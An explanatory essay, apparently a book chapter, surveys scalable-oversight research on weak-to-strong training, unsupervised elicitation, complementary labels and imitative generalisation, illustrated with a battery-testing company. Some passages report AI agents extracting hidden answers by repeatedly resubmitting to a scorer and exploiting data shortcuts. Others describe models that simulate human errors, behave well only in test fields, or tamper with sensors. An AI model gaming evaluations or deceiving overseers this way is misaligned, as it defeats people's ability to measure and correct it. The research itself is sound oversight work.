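Even a well-tested forecaster can become unreliable if a planner learns from it. The planner will increasingly make the kinds of proposals the forecaster overrates, and the old records may contain nothing to correct the error. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) measured how quickly this can happen. The planner in the study suggested changes to how developers train small language models. Running every suggestion would have cost millions of dollars, so GPT-6 Sol forecast the gain from each one, and the planner learned from the forecasts.

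Lin and colleagues put 100 experiment records in the forecaster's prompt instead of training it on past experiments. Early in the planner's training, the forecaster picked the better of two proposals 72 percent of the time. By the end, its accuracy had fallen to 37 percent, which is below chance. In another version, they stopped four times to run the proposals that the forecaster rated highest, and added the measured results to its prompt. This took 136 further runs and kept the accuracy between 61 and 69 percent.

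The two versions produced different proposals, so the comparison is not quite fair. A fairer comparison used the same proposals with both sets of records. The forecaster ranked 46 percent of pairs correctly with the original 100 records and 61 percent with the updated records, so the fresh results improved its forecasts. The study did not test whether training the forecaster on the records would improve its forecasts further.

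Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a planner on 300 records, but its proposals did not consistently improve. Putting the same records in the planner's prompt worked better when the records came from the same families of models. When the researchers withheld every record from one family, records from the others barely helped with that family. A battery company's past records might likewise be of little help when it moves to a new class of molecule.

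A forecaster's errors can spread to the planner. In one case, the forecaster predicted that a change to the optimizer, the part of training that adjusts a model's internal weights, would help one family of models, but the change did harm. With the original records, the share of training proposals for that family that used the change rose from 30 to 79 percent. After Lin and colleagues measured the change's effect and added the results to the records, the share fell to 8 percent. Running the highest-rated proposals also worked better than running random ones, probably because it caught errors before the planner learned them.

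The 40 battery candidates carry a similar risk even if nobody is training a planner. The simulation ranked them highest among 20,000 molecules, so they will include many whose performance it overestimates. The manager could have engineers measure five of the top-ranked molecules, add the results to the records, and rank the rest again before she commits to the full test.

Models look much stronger when they can learn from results as they work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems. The model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the result and designs the next one, for up to 40 hours of computing time. At least two human experts tried each problem under the same conditions, and the best expert attempt became the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than that standard and, by the paper's measure, used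 computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37).

The same model had the top average in *Science Prediction Universe*, at only 0.478. Feedback probably explains part of the contrast, since a researcher who can try an idea, see it fail and try another does not need to forecast well. But the two studies cover different fields and measure different things. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems with quick feedback and easily verified results, whereas a company whose hot test takes six weeks gets eight rounds of feedback a year. Jaffe and Sherburn's result therefore applies better to the quick parts of the battery plan, such as warming a few charged cells, than to the two-year trial.

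### Labels that only rule an answer out

Measured results are expensive, and sometimes an expert can say only that one answer is wrong. A cardiologist, for example, may be sure that a patient does not have heart disease without knowing what the illness is. A label that names one wrong option is called a *complementary label*. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use these labels to measure a model's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers.

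Suppose the company has kept old failed cells, and a model names the main cause of each failure: gas, electrolyte breakdown, metal deposits or a cracked electrode. Each of the company's four specialists can recognise only one of these causes. For each cell, the manager picks a specialist at random and asks whether the failure belongs to that person's field. A yes identifies the cause, and a no rules out one of the four.

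A supervisor can calculate the model's accuracy from how often it picks an option that a specialist has ruled out. Let A be the model's accuracy and K the number of options.

- The model is wrong with probability 1 − A.
- If the ruled-out option is equally likely to be any of the K − 1 wrong ones, it matches the model's wrong answer with probability 1/(K − 1).
- If the model is right, its answer cannot be the ruled-out option.

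The model therefore picks the ruled-out option at a rate r = (1 − A)/(K − 1), which rearranges to

A = 1 − (K − 1) × r

If there are four options and the model picks the ruled-out one 10 percent of the time, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.10, or 70 percent. Calling it 90 percent accurate would be a mistake, because a wrong answer goes unnoticed whenever the specialist rules out a different option.

These rule-outs carry less information than correct answers, so the manager needs more of them. Yin and colleagues show that an equally precise estimate takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. With four options and 70 percent accuracy, that is about 3.9 rule-outs for every correct answer. The estimate would typically be off by 4.6 percentage points with 100 correct answers and by 9 with 100 rule-outs.

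If the manager asks random questions about 400 cells, she can expect about 100 yeses and 300 noes. Yin and colleagues combine the estimates from the two kinds of answer and give more weight to the more precise one, which would reduce the typical error to about 3.4 points. The noes are therefore worth keeping even when she has some correct answers.

Their experiments used questions with known answers and generated the rule-outs from those answers, so every rule-out was correct. This tested the arithmetic but not how accurately specialists rule out answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, GPT-5 Nano's accuracy over the full set was 78.0 percent. Three estimates, each from 300 rule-outs, averaged 77.0 percent with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. The weighted combination of both kinds of label averaged 78.0 percent with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

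The method worked poorly on a set of Japanese financial reports. The model had to assign each company to one of 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time. By the formula, one correct answer is worth about 71 rule-outs under these conditions. On the original set of 496 reports, correct answers gave an accuracy estimate of 19 percent and rule-outs alone gave 11 percent, with a typical error of about 16 points. A larger set reduced that error to about 6 points. With so many options and such low accuracy, the manager would do better to pay for a few correct answers.

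Yin and colleagues also used rule-outs to improve AI systems. Two automated search methods generated many workflows for a model and used the rule-outs to choose among them. The chosen workflows beat hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. This is encouraging, but some of the gain may come from the automated search itself, and for each method they reported the better-performing of two versions of the score.

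The formula holds only if the specialist is chosen at random. If the manager instead lets specialists volunteer which options to rule out, they will tend to reject the obviously wrong ones, which the model rarely picks. Suppose the model is right 70 percent of the time and all its errors fall on one tempting option, but specialists rule that option out for only one cell in ten instead of one in three. The model then picks a ruled-out option 3 percent of the time, and the formula gives an accuracy of 91 percent.

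Wrong rule-outs lower the estimate instead. If 5 percent of the specialists' "no" answers reject the true cause, a model that is 70 percent accurate will appear to be 61 percent accurate, because the formula multiplies every such error by three. The specialists' fields may also overlap, or a cell may fail from gas and metal deposits at once, and then the question has no single right answer. Yin and colleagues point to existing methods for handling biased and mistaken labels but did not test them here.

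The method also needs a list of options whose wrong answers specialists can divide among themselves. "What will fail first?" has a natural list of this kind, unlike "Will this plan work?" Even with such a list, a model that is 70 percent accurate over many cells may be wrong about this one. For a single plan, the manager can more directly use what a specialist rules out. If the gas specialist is sure that the new additive cannot release gas, the manager can spend the money for the gas test on another risk.

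## Extending supervision from questions with known answers to questions without

Past trials and specialists' rule-outs help with questions that somebody can at least partly answer, but the battery plan contains many claims that nobody at the company can judge. The company's chemists can look up whether a solvent boils below 65 °C, and they could write 500 such questions with correct answers in a week. They cannot tell whether a new additive will slowly release gas, and the company has several thousand claims of that kind in plans that nobody carried out. It also has a language model trained on much of the published battery research, which may be able to judge some of these hard claims better than the chemists can. However, the manager has no answer key for those claims with which to train or check the model.

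Researchers have tried three ways to extend supervision to questions without known answers. *Easy-to-hard generalisation* trains the model on questions people can answer, in the hope that it also answers harder ones truthfully. *Weak-to-strong generalisation* trains it on the imperfect labels of a weaker supervisor. *Unsupervised elicitation* uses no correct labels and tries to draw out what the model already represents as true.

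### Why a model's answers can differ from what it has learned

Self-supervised training makes a language model better at predicting text, whether or not the text is true. Learning which reactions occur helps the model predict a good chemistry paper, but to predict a forum post by someone who misunderstands batteries, it has to reproduce the misunderstanding. The model can therefore have learned the right answer to a question and still give the wrong one because the prompt resembles text in which people get it wrong.

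Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) produced this effect on purpose in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* by starting each prompt with several wrongly answered questions. Most of the models they tested lost little accuracy, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80 to 71 percent. A small classifier that used the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing text) instead of its answers was still about 84 percent accurate, so the activations still contained information about the correct answers.

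Training on people's labels can create a similar gap. Suppose the chemists label 1,000 hard claims and get 200 wrong, all because they believe additives containing fluorine never release gas. A model that answers truthfully will match 80 percent of their labels, while a model that predicts what the chemists would say can match all of them. Training favors the second model, which alignment researchers call a *human simulator*, and more labels from the same chemists would strengthen the effect. If the chemists' errors were random, there would be no such pattern for a model to learn.

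### Training on easy questions

In easy-to-hard generalisation, developers collect questions whose answers people can verify, train the model on them, and then ask it the hard questions without further labels. The chemists are nearly always right about boiling points, so their labels on those questions will not teach the model their mistake about fluorine, but the labels will not stop the model from repeating that mistake either. A truthful model and a human simulator give the same answers to every easy question, so the result depends on which is easier to learn.

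The easy questions can be surprisingly different from the hard ones. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that uses a model's activations, on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. The probe ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one 87 percent of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and 67 percent with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The larger model's result is encouraging, although the probe did less well on some of the study's other tasks.

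Difficulty may also be the wrong thing to vary. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Ansh argues that the fields people can evaluate are not always the easier ones. Designing secure cryptography may be as hard as AI safety research, but people have worked on it longer and can judge the results better. Ansh would therefore train models on demanding fields with reliable answers and rely on the skill transferring to a similar field without them.

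The company could try this with conductivity, which a laboratory can measure quickly even when it is hard to predict. Questions about conductivity might prepare a model for questions about gas better than a list of boiling points would. But skill does not always carry over between related problems. For example, the agents in *Science Prediction Universe* forecast conductivity well but voltage limits badly. Ansh adds that a scheming model could probably tell the fields used for testing from the ones people care about, and behave well only in the test fields.

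### Training on a weaker supervisor's labels

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens when a supervisor labels questions that are partly beyond it. They used a small model in place of the human supervisor, which made the experiments quick to run. They trained the small model on correct answers, then had it label new questions. They then trained a much stronger model on those labels, which contained many mistakes. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct answers to set an upper limit for comparison.

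They measured success as the *performance gap recovered*, the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the ceiling that the strong model covers:

performance gap recovered = (result − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

If the weak supervisor judges 60 percent of claims correctly and the ceiling is 80 percent, a strong model that reaches 75 percent after training on the weak labels has recovered (75 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 75 percent, of the gap. A score of zero means the strong model did no better than its supervisor.

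This measure can mislead the manager. A model that has recovered 75 percent of the gap in this example is still wrong about one claim in four. The measure is also unstable when the gap is small. If the supervisor is 78 percent accurate and the ceiling is 80 percent, one percentage point is half the gap. Calculating the measure also requires correct answers, so she could use it on the company's past trials but not on the claims she most wants to judge.

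Burns and colleagues tested models from the GPT-4 family on 22 sets of language questions, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people prefer. The strong model did better than its supervisor in almost every test. On the language questions, the largest models often recovered more than half the gap between the supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. On chess, they recovered over 40 percent when the supervisor was only somewhat weaker and almost nothing when it was very weak. On the ChatGPT comparisons, which are probably the closest of the three tasks to choosing between two plans, they usually recovered about 10 percent.

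A strong model can beat its supervisor partly because it has trouble copying the supervisor's errors. Larger students copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones, even though all were trained to match the supervisor's labels. But they still copied some, and when the supervisor was much weaker, the student's accuracy on the ChatGPT task often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best point would have recovered about 5 percentage points more of the gap on that task and 15 on the language questions, but finding that point requires correct answers.

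*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by mathematical analysis. The weak supervisor must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, and the strong model must not train on its labels for too long. If the chemists label hard claims, they should therefore give a probability for each one, and the manager should use past trials to test whether their probabilities are well calibrated.

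Burns and colleagues also tried to improve the results, but each method that helped worked only on some tasks. One method adds a term to the training objective that rewards the strong model for confidence in its own answer, even when the supervisor's label disagrees. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the typical recovery on language questions from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. In chess, it helped to use a chain of models, each labelling puzzles for a slightly stronger one.

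The remaining method uses unlabelled data. Before training on the weak labels, Burns and colleagues had the strong model predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including the replies people disliked, without telling it which ones they preferred. This recovered a further 10 to 20 percentage points of the gap. The company could do the same with its unscored plans and laboratory reports at little cost. The result would be worth checking on held-out trials, since some of the ChatGPT replies came from people or stronger models and may have revealed something about what a good reply looks like.

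The method may work less well with human supervisors than it did in the experiments. Language models have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so they may imitate a chemist's mistakes much more easily than a small model's. The strong models had also probably seen text related to many of the test questions, whereas nobody has written about a new additive. Burns and colleagues ran one small test of this second concern. An old image classifier labelled pictures for newer models that had never trained on labels, and the newer models still did better than the classifier.

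Weak-to-strong training can also start from better labels. Ansh suggests having a human rater ask the model to criticise both of its answers before choosing one, and training only on choices the rater was confident about. One commenter on the post suggests that when the strong model is unsure what its supervisor wants, it could write test questions simple enough for the supervisor to label well. Another doubts that any weak-to-strong method could withstand a model that intentionally subverts it, and expects some forms of assisted oversight to do better. Burns and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because their strong models had no reason to resist.

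### Finding answers without labels

*Contrast-consistent search*, the method behind the 84 percent classifier above, uses the fact that a claim and its negation cannot both be true. It takes a set of yes-or-no questions, such as "Does this additive release gas?", and writes out each one twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It records the model's activations for both versions, then subtracts the average over all the "yes" versions from the activations for each "yes" version, and does the same for "no". This keeps the probe from just detecting which word came last.

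The probe turns each version into a probability of being true. Let p₁ be the probability for "yes" and p₂ the probability for "no". Training adjusts the probe to make this quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

[p₁ − (1 − p₂)]² + min(p₁, p₂)²

The first part is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when either probability is close to zero, which prevents the probe from answering 50 percent to everything. Neither part uses the correct answer. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, or 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25.

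Burns and colleagues tested this method on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, the method was 71.2 percent accurate, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct answers. The method separates answers into two groups but does not determine which group is true. The researchers reported the accuracy of whichever assignment scored higher, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without them. The manager could identify the true group with a few dozen of her chemists' easy questions.

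A later method, *internal coherence maximisation*, looks for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, score each set of labels in two ways. The first is how well the model can predict each label from all the others. If it gives each of four labels a probability of 0.9, the logarithms add up to −0.42, and if it gives each only 0.6, they add up to −2.04, so the first set scores higher. But a set that labels every claim "true" is also easy to predict. The score therefore subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as labelling both "A outlasts B" and "B outlasts A" as true:

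score = α × (sum of log probabilities) − (number of contradictions)

Here α sets the weight given to predictability. Trying every possible set of labels would take too long, so the method starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks a claim, gives it the label with the highest probability under the model, given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. Early in the search, it also keeps some changes that lower the score, so that it can recover from a bad start. Finally, the developers fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

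Llama models trained this way were almost as accurate as those trained on correct labels. They judged solutions to school mathematics problems with 77.0 percent accuracy, compared with 78.1 percent for models trained on correct labels. On common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9 and 92.0 percent. Contrast-consistent search reached 67 and 63 percent on the same tasks. Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of their own findings, and one of them replicated the results with different code.

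Another test comes closer to the manager's situation because the model was better at it than people were. The task was to tell which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. Human annotators were right 60 percent of the time. The model reached 79.7 percent without labels and 80.5 percent with correct ones. If the annotators count as the weak supervisor, the model without labels recovered about 96 percent of the gap between their accuracy and the accuracy it reached with correct labels.

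Wen and colleagues also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. One of Anthropic's reward models scored it as highly on average as an assistant trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. They suspect that the human labels were better in those two subjects. Using human labels still makes sense where people can provide reliable ones.

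To show where the method fails, they invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to pick the better poem in each pair. It did no better than guessing, since nothing it had learned connects good poetry with the sun. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, helps explain this by arguing that such methods work by favoring the set of answers to which the pretrained model assigns the highest probability as a whole. They therefore depend on how well that model reflects the world. If the company's cells use an unusual electrode, a coherent set of labels may describe which additives work in published cells rather than in the company's.

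### When truth is not the most prominent pattern

Many properties other than truth are consistent. Suppose a probe answers with certainty, "yes" if a molecule contains fluorine and "no" if it doesn't. For each question, it gives one answer a probability of 1 and the other 0, so it scores perfectly on the formula for contrast-consistent search even though it only detects fluorine.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) proves this for arbitrary features. In the paper's experiments, unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent in the activations, such as the opinion of a character mentioned in the prompt. Farquhar and colleagues expect future unsupervised methods to have the same trouble separating what a model has learned from what a simulated character would say. In the battery plan, the most prominent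 feature of a claim might be how confidently the planner states it.

Canavan and colleagues extended this criticism to more methods and more realistic data. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because truth was the most prominent feature in the data, true and false examples were about equally common, and every question had an answer the model could give. They built data sets that lacked each of these properties and tested prompting methods, probes and easy-to-hard generalisation on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. To save compute, they replaced internal coherence maximisation with a related method in which the model repeatedly labels examples using its own earlier labels.

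To make another feature more prominent than truth, they gave the smaller model pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, one right and one wrong, and added that a professor agreed with one of the two, which they picked at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding extra punctuation to one of the solutions changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its verb tense did so by less than 2, presumably because these features are less prominent to the model.

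The same thing happened with features that were already in the data. When the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct, the answers from nearly every method matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the answers from all but one method matched the comments' toxicity at least as well as their explicitness. The prompts stated clearly what the researchers wanted, so a manager cannot solve the problem just by asking for the truth.

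The damage from unbalanced data was less consistent. When the unlabelled mathematics solutions were all correct, contrast-consistent search did much worse than with a balanced set. When they were all wrong, it did as well or better, which surprised the researchers. When 99 or 100 percent of the computer command sequences in the training data were safe, no method trained on them ranked safe sequences above malicious ones more than 75 percent of the time. The probe trained on number comparisons still scored 87 percent on the larger model because it never used the unbalanced data. Battery claims are likely to be unbalanced too. Only 12 of the 60 latest additives worked, and a fault such as producing gas in a hot car may affect one additive in a hundred.

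The last challenge was to recognise questions that have no answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions and measured what share of the spread in scores came from the mathematics. A method that gave every opinion a middling score could approach 100 percent, and one that gave equally confident scores to both would get 50 percent. Every method without access to correct labels stayed below 60 percent, including some that ranked the mathematics solutions well.

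A shorter account by the same team, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), gives two reasons. Some methods had learned to distinguish mathematics from politics instead of correct answers from incorrect ones. The method that reused its own labels ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct. The question of whether cells will last 1,300 cycles may also be impossible to answer from existing knowledge, and these results give the manager no reason to treat a confident score as evidence that the model can answer it.

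Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. They trained a probe on labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones at the same time, so that the easy questions would steer it away from irrelevant features. They also combined 128 or 256 different probes, hoping that at least some tracked the truth. Some of these combinations were unaffected by political leaning when classifying facts, but toxicity still influenced them on the online comments. No remedy worked reliably across the three challenges. The researchers also tried a correction from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and adjusts each group separately to remove prominent features, but it helped little when they added the professor's opinion.

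The study did not include weak-to-strong training or methods that fine-tune the whole model. Its models are from 2024 and had to answer without reasoning first, and current models may well be better at ignoring a professor. Still, its most important warning does not depend on the model. People most want these methods for questions where they have no correct answers, and there they would not notice if a method failed.

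The manager can test for such failures on questions whose answers she knows. She could take 50 claims that past trials have settled, add a confident but wrong opinion from a well-known chemist to half of them, and check whether the scores for that half match the trial results or the chemist's opinion. If the method fails this test, she has good reason not to use it, but it could pass and still not work on new claims.

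### Automated researchers on the weak-to-strong problem

Weak-to-strong training is unusual among problems in AI safety because anyone who has the correct answers can score a proposed solution automatically. Anthropic used it in 2026 to test whether AI agents could do this kind of research themselves. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a half-billion-parameter model. The main data were pairs of chat replies, and the trained model had to predict which reply in each pair people preferred.

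Two of the researchers had already spent seven days tuning four published methods, and the best recovered 23 percent of the gap. The agents recovered 97 percent within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000. They worked separately, chose and ran their own experiments, and shared findings on a forum. They did better when each began with a different rough direction. Without a starting direction, they soon converged on a few similar ideas.

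One of their methods, which recovered 93 percent, combines several ideas from this line of research. It trains a probe by contrast-consistent search, then trains the strong model mostly on examples where the probe and the weak labels agree. It also adjusts the model so that its preference stays the same when the order of the replies is swapped. So weak labels and consistency can complement each other, at least where neither is badly misleading.

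The 97 percent is probably higher than the best method would score on new data. The agents couldn't see the correct answers, but they could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made the test more like practice material. In one extreme case, an agent trained the same model from many random starting points, kept the version with the best score, and used it to train the next one.

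Agents also got answers out of the scoring program by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and checking whether the score went up. The same method would work on the manager's 60 held-out trials. If a planner can submit 60 yes-or-no forecasts and see its accuracy, each changed forecast moves the score up or down by 1.7 percentage points, and the planner has every answer after at most 61 submissions. Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around ten over hundreds of hours. It is safer to set some trials aside and use them once, after all the training is finished.

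Agents also found shortcuts in the data. On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right. On coding, agents worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right, and some ran the code to see whether it worked. The researchers had not predicted any of these shortcuts. Some even worked on the harder questions meant to expose them, so a good score on unfamiliar questions does not prove that a method found the truth. The manager of a real plan would want it tested, but in this experiment running the code bypassed the supervision under study.

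To see which ideas would carry over, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to their settings. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, where it relied on the strong model's untrained answers, which were much worse. They also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the range of chance. They had tried only one simple way of asking for the model's preferences, and suspect they did not draw them out well enough.

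In early runs of the experiment, the researchers had Claude write a large pool of specific research ideas in advance. Agents working from this pool made much slower progress than agents that started with a rough direction and adapted. Many ideas that sounded principled did not work. These results are preliminary, but they fit those of *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, where early scores did not reliably predict how individual ideas turned out.

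## Putting what a model has learned from data into a form people can judge

Even if a model answers truthfully, the manager has to take its answers on trust. *Imitative generalisation* is a proposal for giving people the knowledge behind the answers. Developers would search for background knowledge that people find plausible and can use to predict the labelled data. People would then use that knowledge to judge new cases themselves.

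An overseer who lacks the model's knowledge can easily approve a bad plan. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report on getting models to disclose what they have learned, describes a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planning program looks for actions whose predicted recordings look good to people, and some of these may work by tampering with the cameras. In the battery company, the planner might pick an additive that coats the sensor in each test cell, so that the cell appears healthy while it wears out. A model that predicts the readings well may have learned about the coating, but the manager sees only the readings. Friedl (2026) and four co-authors formalise the problem as training an agent to report its beliefs honestly, even about things hidden from the person who asks.

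Training the model on questions people can answer may produce a human simulator, which only answers as people would. Paul Christiano attributed this partly to the model's *prior*. A person's prior is what she considers likely before seeing the data. A neural network has something similar, because its design and training make it learn some patterns more readily than others. *Notes on Learning the Prior* explains his argument that the network's prior may favor the simulator. Christiano proposed using a human prior instead.

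### Huskies on snow and on grass

Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano, illustrates it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* with photographs of dogs. Some of the photographs are labelled by breed, and every husky in these is standing on snow. In the unlabelled photographs, some huskies are standing on grass. A neural network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that resembles a wolf, or that any picture with a lot of white in the lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photographs perfectly, and nothing in the network's design favours the first, so the network may fail to recognise a husky on grass.

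People who know what dogs are but cannot tell breeds apart would still find the first rule far more believable. Barnes would therefore have a computer search for a written guide to dog breeds that scores well on both how plausible people find it and how accurately they label the known photographs when they follow it. The highest-scoring guide should describe the dog instead of the snow, and people can then use it to label the huskies on grass.

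In the general version, D is the labelled data, D′ is the unlabelled data, x is a question, y is its answer and z is the background knowledge. The search looks for the version of z with the highest score:

z* = argmax over z of [log prior(z) + sum over D of log P(y | x, z)]

The first term measures how plausible people find z before they see the data. The second measures how likely the known answers would be if z were true. *Notes on Learning the Prior* derives the formula from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by the probability of the data. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, provided the data points are independent.

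Nobody could rate every possible z against every data point by hand, so the scheme trains three models to imitate people's judgements.

1. People rate the plausibility of many versions of z, or pick the more plausible of two, and the first model learns to predict their ratings.
2. People look at a question from D with its known answer and judge how likely that answer would be if everything in z were true. The second model learns to predict these judgements.
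3. The search uses both models to score new versions of z. People keep rating the versions it finds, so that the models do not have to judge text unlike anything they trained on.
4. People use the winner, z*, to answer a random sample of questions from D′. The third model learns to imitate their answers and then answers the rest.

For the battery company, D could be the 300 past trials and D′ the 20,000 untested molecules. The winning z would be a handbook on additives. The company's chemists would use it to forecast results for perhaps 500 molecules picked at random, and the third model would forecast results for the other 19,500.

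In this arrangement, people do the difficult step of generalizing from old cases to new ones. The third model only has to extend their answers to more questions of the same kind, and the chemists can check any of its forecasts by making their own. These checks show how good the forecasts are on average, but they would probably miss a model that gives one disastrous answer in 100,000. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that a model could imitate people only as a means to some other goal, and stop when imitation no longer served that goal.

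### When the data overrule a sensible prior

The two husky rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on people's prior, however many photographs there are. The prior has much less influence if the less sensible rule fits even slightly better.

Suppose two theories could explain the company's past trials. Under theory A, an additive works if it forms a stable film on the electrode, and under theory B, it works if the engineers tested it in the newer of their two ovens. The chemists give A a log prior of −2 and B a log prior of −8, so they consider A about 400 times as likely. But each past result has a probability of 0.8 under A and 0.9 under B.

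| Past results | Score of theory A | Score of theory B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −2 + 10 × ln 0.8 = −4.2 | −8 + 10 × ln 0.9 = −9.1 |
| 100 | −2 + 100 × ln 0.8 = −24.3 | −8 + 100 × ln 0.9 = −18.5 |
| 300 | −2 + 300 × ln 0.8 = −68.9 | −8 + 300 × ln 0.9 = −39.6 |

Each result reduces A's lead by about 0.118, so B overtakes A at the 51st result. To keep A ahead for all 300 results, the chemists would have to consider A about two quadrillion times as likely as B.

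People should be willing to change their minds in response to data, since otherwise the company would learn nothing from its experiments. If B were surprising but correct chemistry, the chemists ought to accept it. But the oven may predict success only because the engineers used the newer one for the additives they thought most promising. Using a handbook based on B, the company would then predict that all 40 new candidates will work if it tests them in the newer oven.

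The company can guard against this in two ways. It can check whether its results are independent. If the 300 trials consist of 30 batches of nearly identical molecules that succeed or fail together, they are worth closer to 30 results, and A still leads, −8.7 to −11.2. It can also look for a better theory. Theory C might be that the film matters and that the engineers favored the newer oven for promising additives. If C has a log prior of −4 and fits as well as B, it overtakes A at the 17th result and B never catches up. But C can win only if the search finds it. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Barnes suggested that people could demonstrate how to revise a hypothesis to make it more plausible or fit the data better, and that a model could learn to imitate them.

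### Why an explanation alone is not enough

In a simpler scheme, the model would forecast each additive's lifetime and explain the forecast, with a penalty for explanations that sound suspicious. But the explanation would not have to reflect how the model made the forecast. A model that had learned the oven pattern could forecast well and still explain its forecasts convincingly in terms of films.

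In imitative generalisation, a handbook scores well only if chemists who follow it predict the past results; the model's own forecasts don't count. If the handbook describes films when the real pattern is about ovens, the chemists will make worse predictions and the handbook will score lower. Barnes made a similar point on AXRP about labels for the parts of a neural network. If a part is labelled "pointy ears" but actually detects boats, people who rely on the label will misidentify the dogs.

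A shared handbook also helps with knowledge that comes from long experience. Barnes's example is two physics experts who disagree about whether to solve a problem by tracking energy or forces. Each has found that their preferred approach usually works better, but neither can prove it without going through hundreds of old problems. The search for z would go through those problems once and record the lesson for anyone to consult later, for example during a debate between two models.

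Writing down what a model has learned might also expose contradictions between its answers to separate questions. In *Learning the smooth prior*, Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher at DeepMind, discusses an example from the economist Tyler Cowen. On Cowen's account, government stimulus makes sense only if supply responds strongly to prices, and a higher minimum wage makes sense only if it does not. A model could defend both policies in separate conversations without anybody noticing the conflict. Likewise, one of an AI's plans might justify a short test by assuming that the rate of aging doubles with every 10 °C, while another uses a lower figure. Irving thinks a working version of the scheme would look for such inconsistencies across conversations.

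### How to write the knowledge down

Barnes told AXRP that the idea seemed the "right sort of direction" but that no version of it yet looked workable. She thought the hardest problem was how to represent z. It has to hold everything a neural network could learn from the data, be about as easy to optimise as a network, and be understandable to people.

Ordinary text meets only the last requirement, and it doesn't always meet that one. Barnes gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A written account of everything it has learned would be enormously long, and people would still understand little of how it works.

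Christiano first imagined z as a text too long to write out in full, which another model would produce piece by piece as people needed it. *Notes on Learning the Prior* quotes a comment from about a year later in which he had largely given up this approach. By then he thought z would have to reflect the structure of the trained network itself. Irving also thinks z is likely to end up as the network's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

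Barnes describes a version in which z is a neural network with notes on what its parts do. The notes might say that one part detects fur, another detects pointed ears, and a third combines them to recognise huskies. People would be suspicious if the "husky" part responded to snow alone. Such notes can be much shorter than a full written procedure. To label photographs using only a written procedure, a blind person would need instructions for calculating every edge from the pixels. With an annotated network, she could read that it had detected fur and pointed ears.

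This version of imitative generalisation is close to *microscope AI*, a proposal by the researcher Chris Olah to train a network, study what it has learned, and have people use that knowledge without relying on the network's own decisions. The main difference is that imitative generalisation searches for a readable network from the start. Both depend on progress in *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside neural networks.

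A handbook could also defeat the purpose by consisting of the single instruction "copy the output of this neural network", which might fit the past data better than any readable theory. Suppose the network gives each of the 300 results a probability of 0.95, compared with 0.8 for theory A. The instruction then gains about 52 points over A, so people would have to consider it more than 10²² times less plausible than A to keep A ahead. The developers would probably have to forbid such instructions outright. Barnes hopes that a handbook that made some of the network's structure readable could score higher than the instruction to copy it, but she doesn't know how to represent z to achieve this.

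### Judging a thousand claims at once

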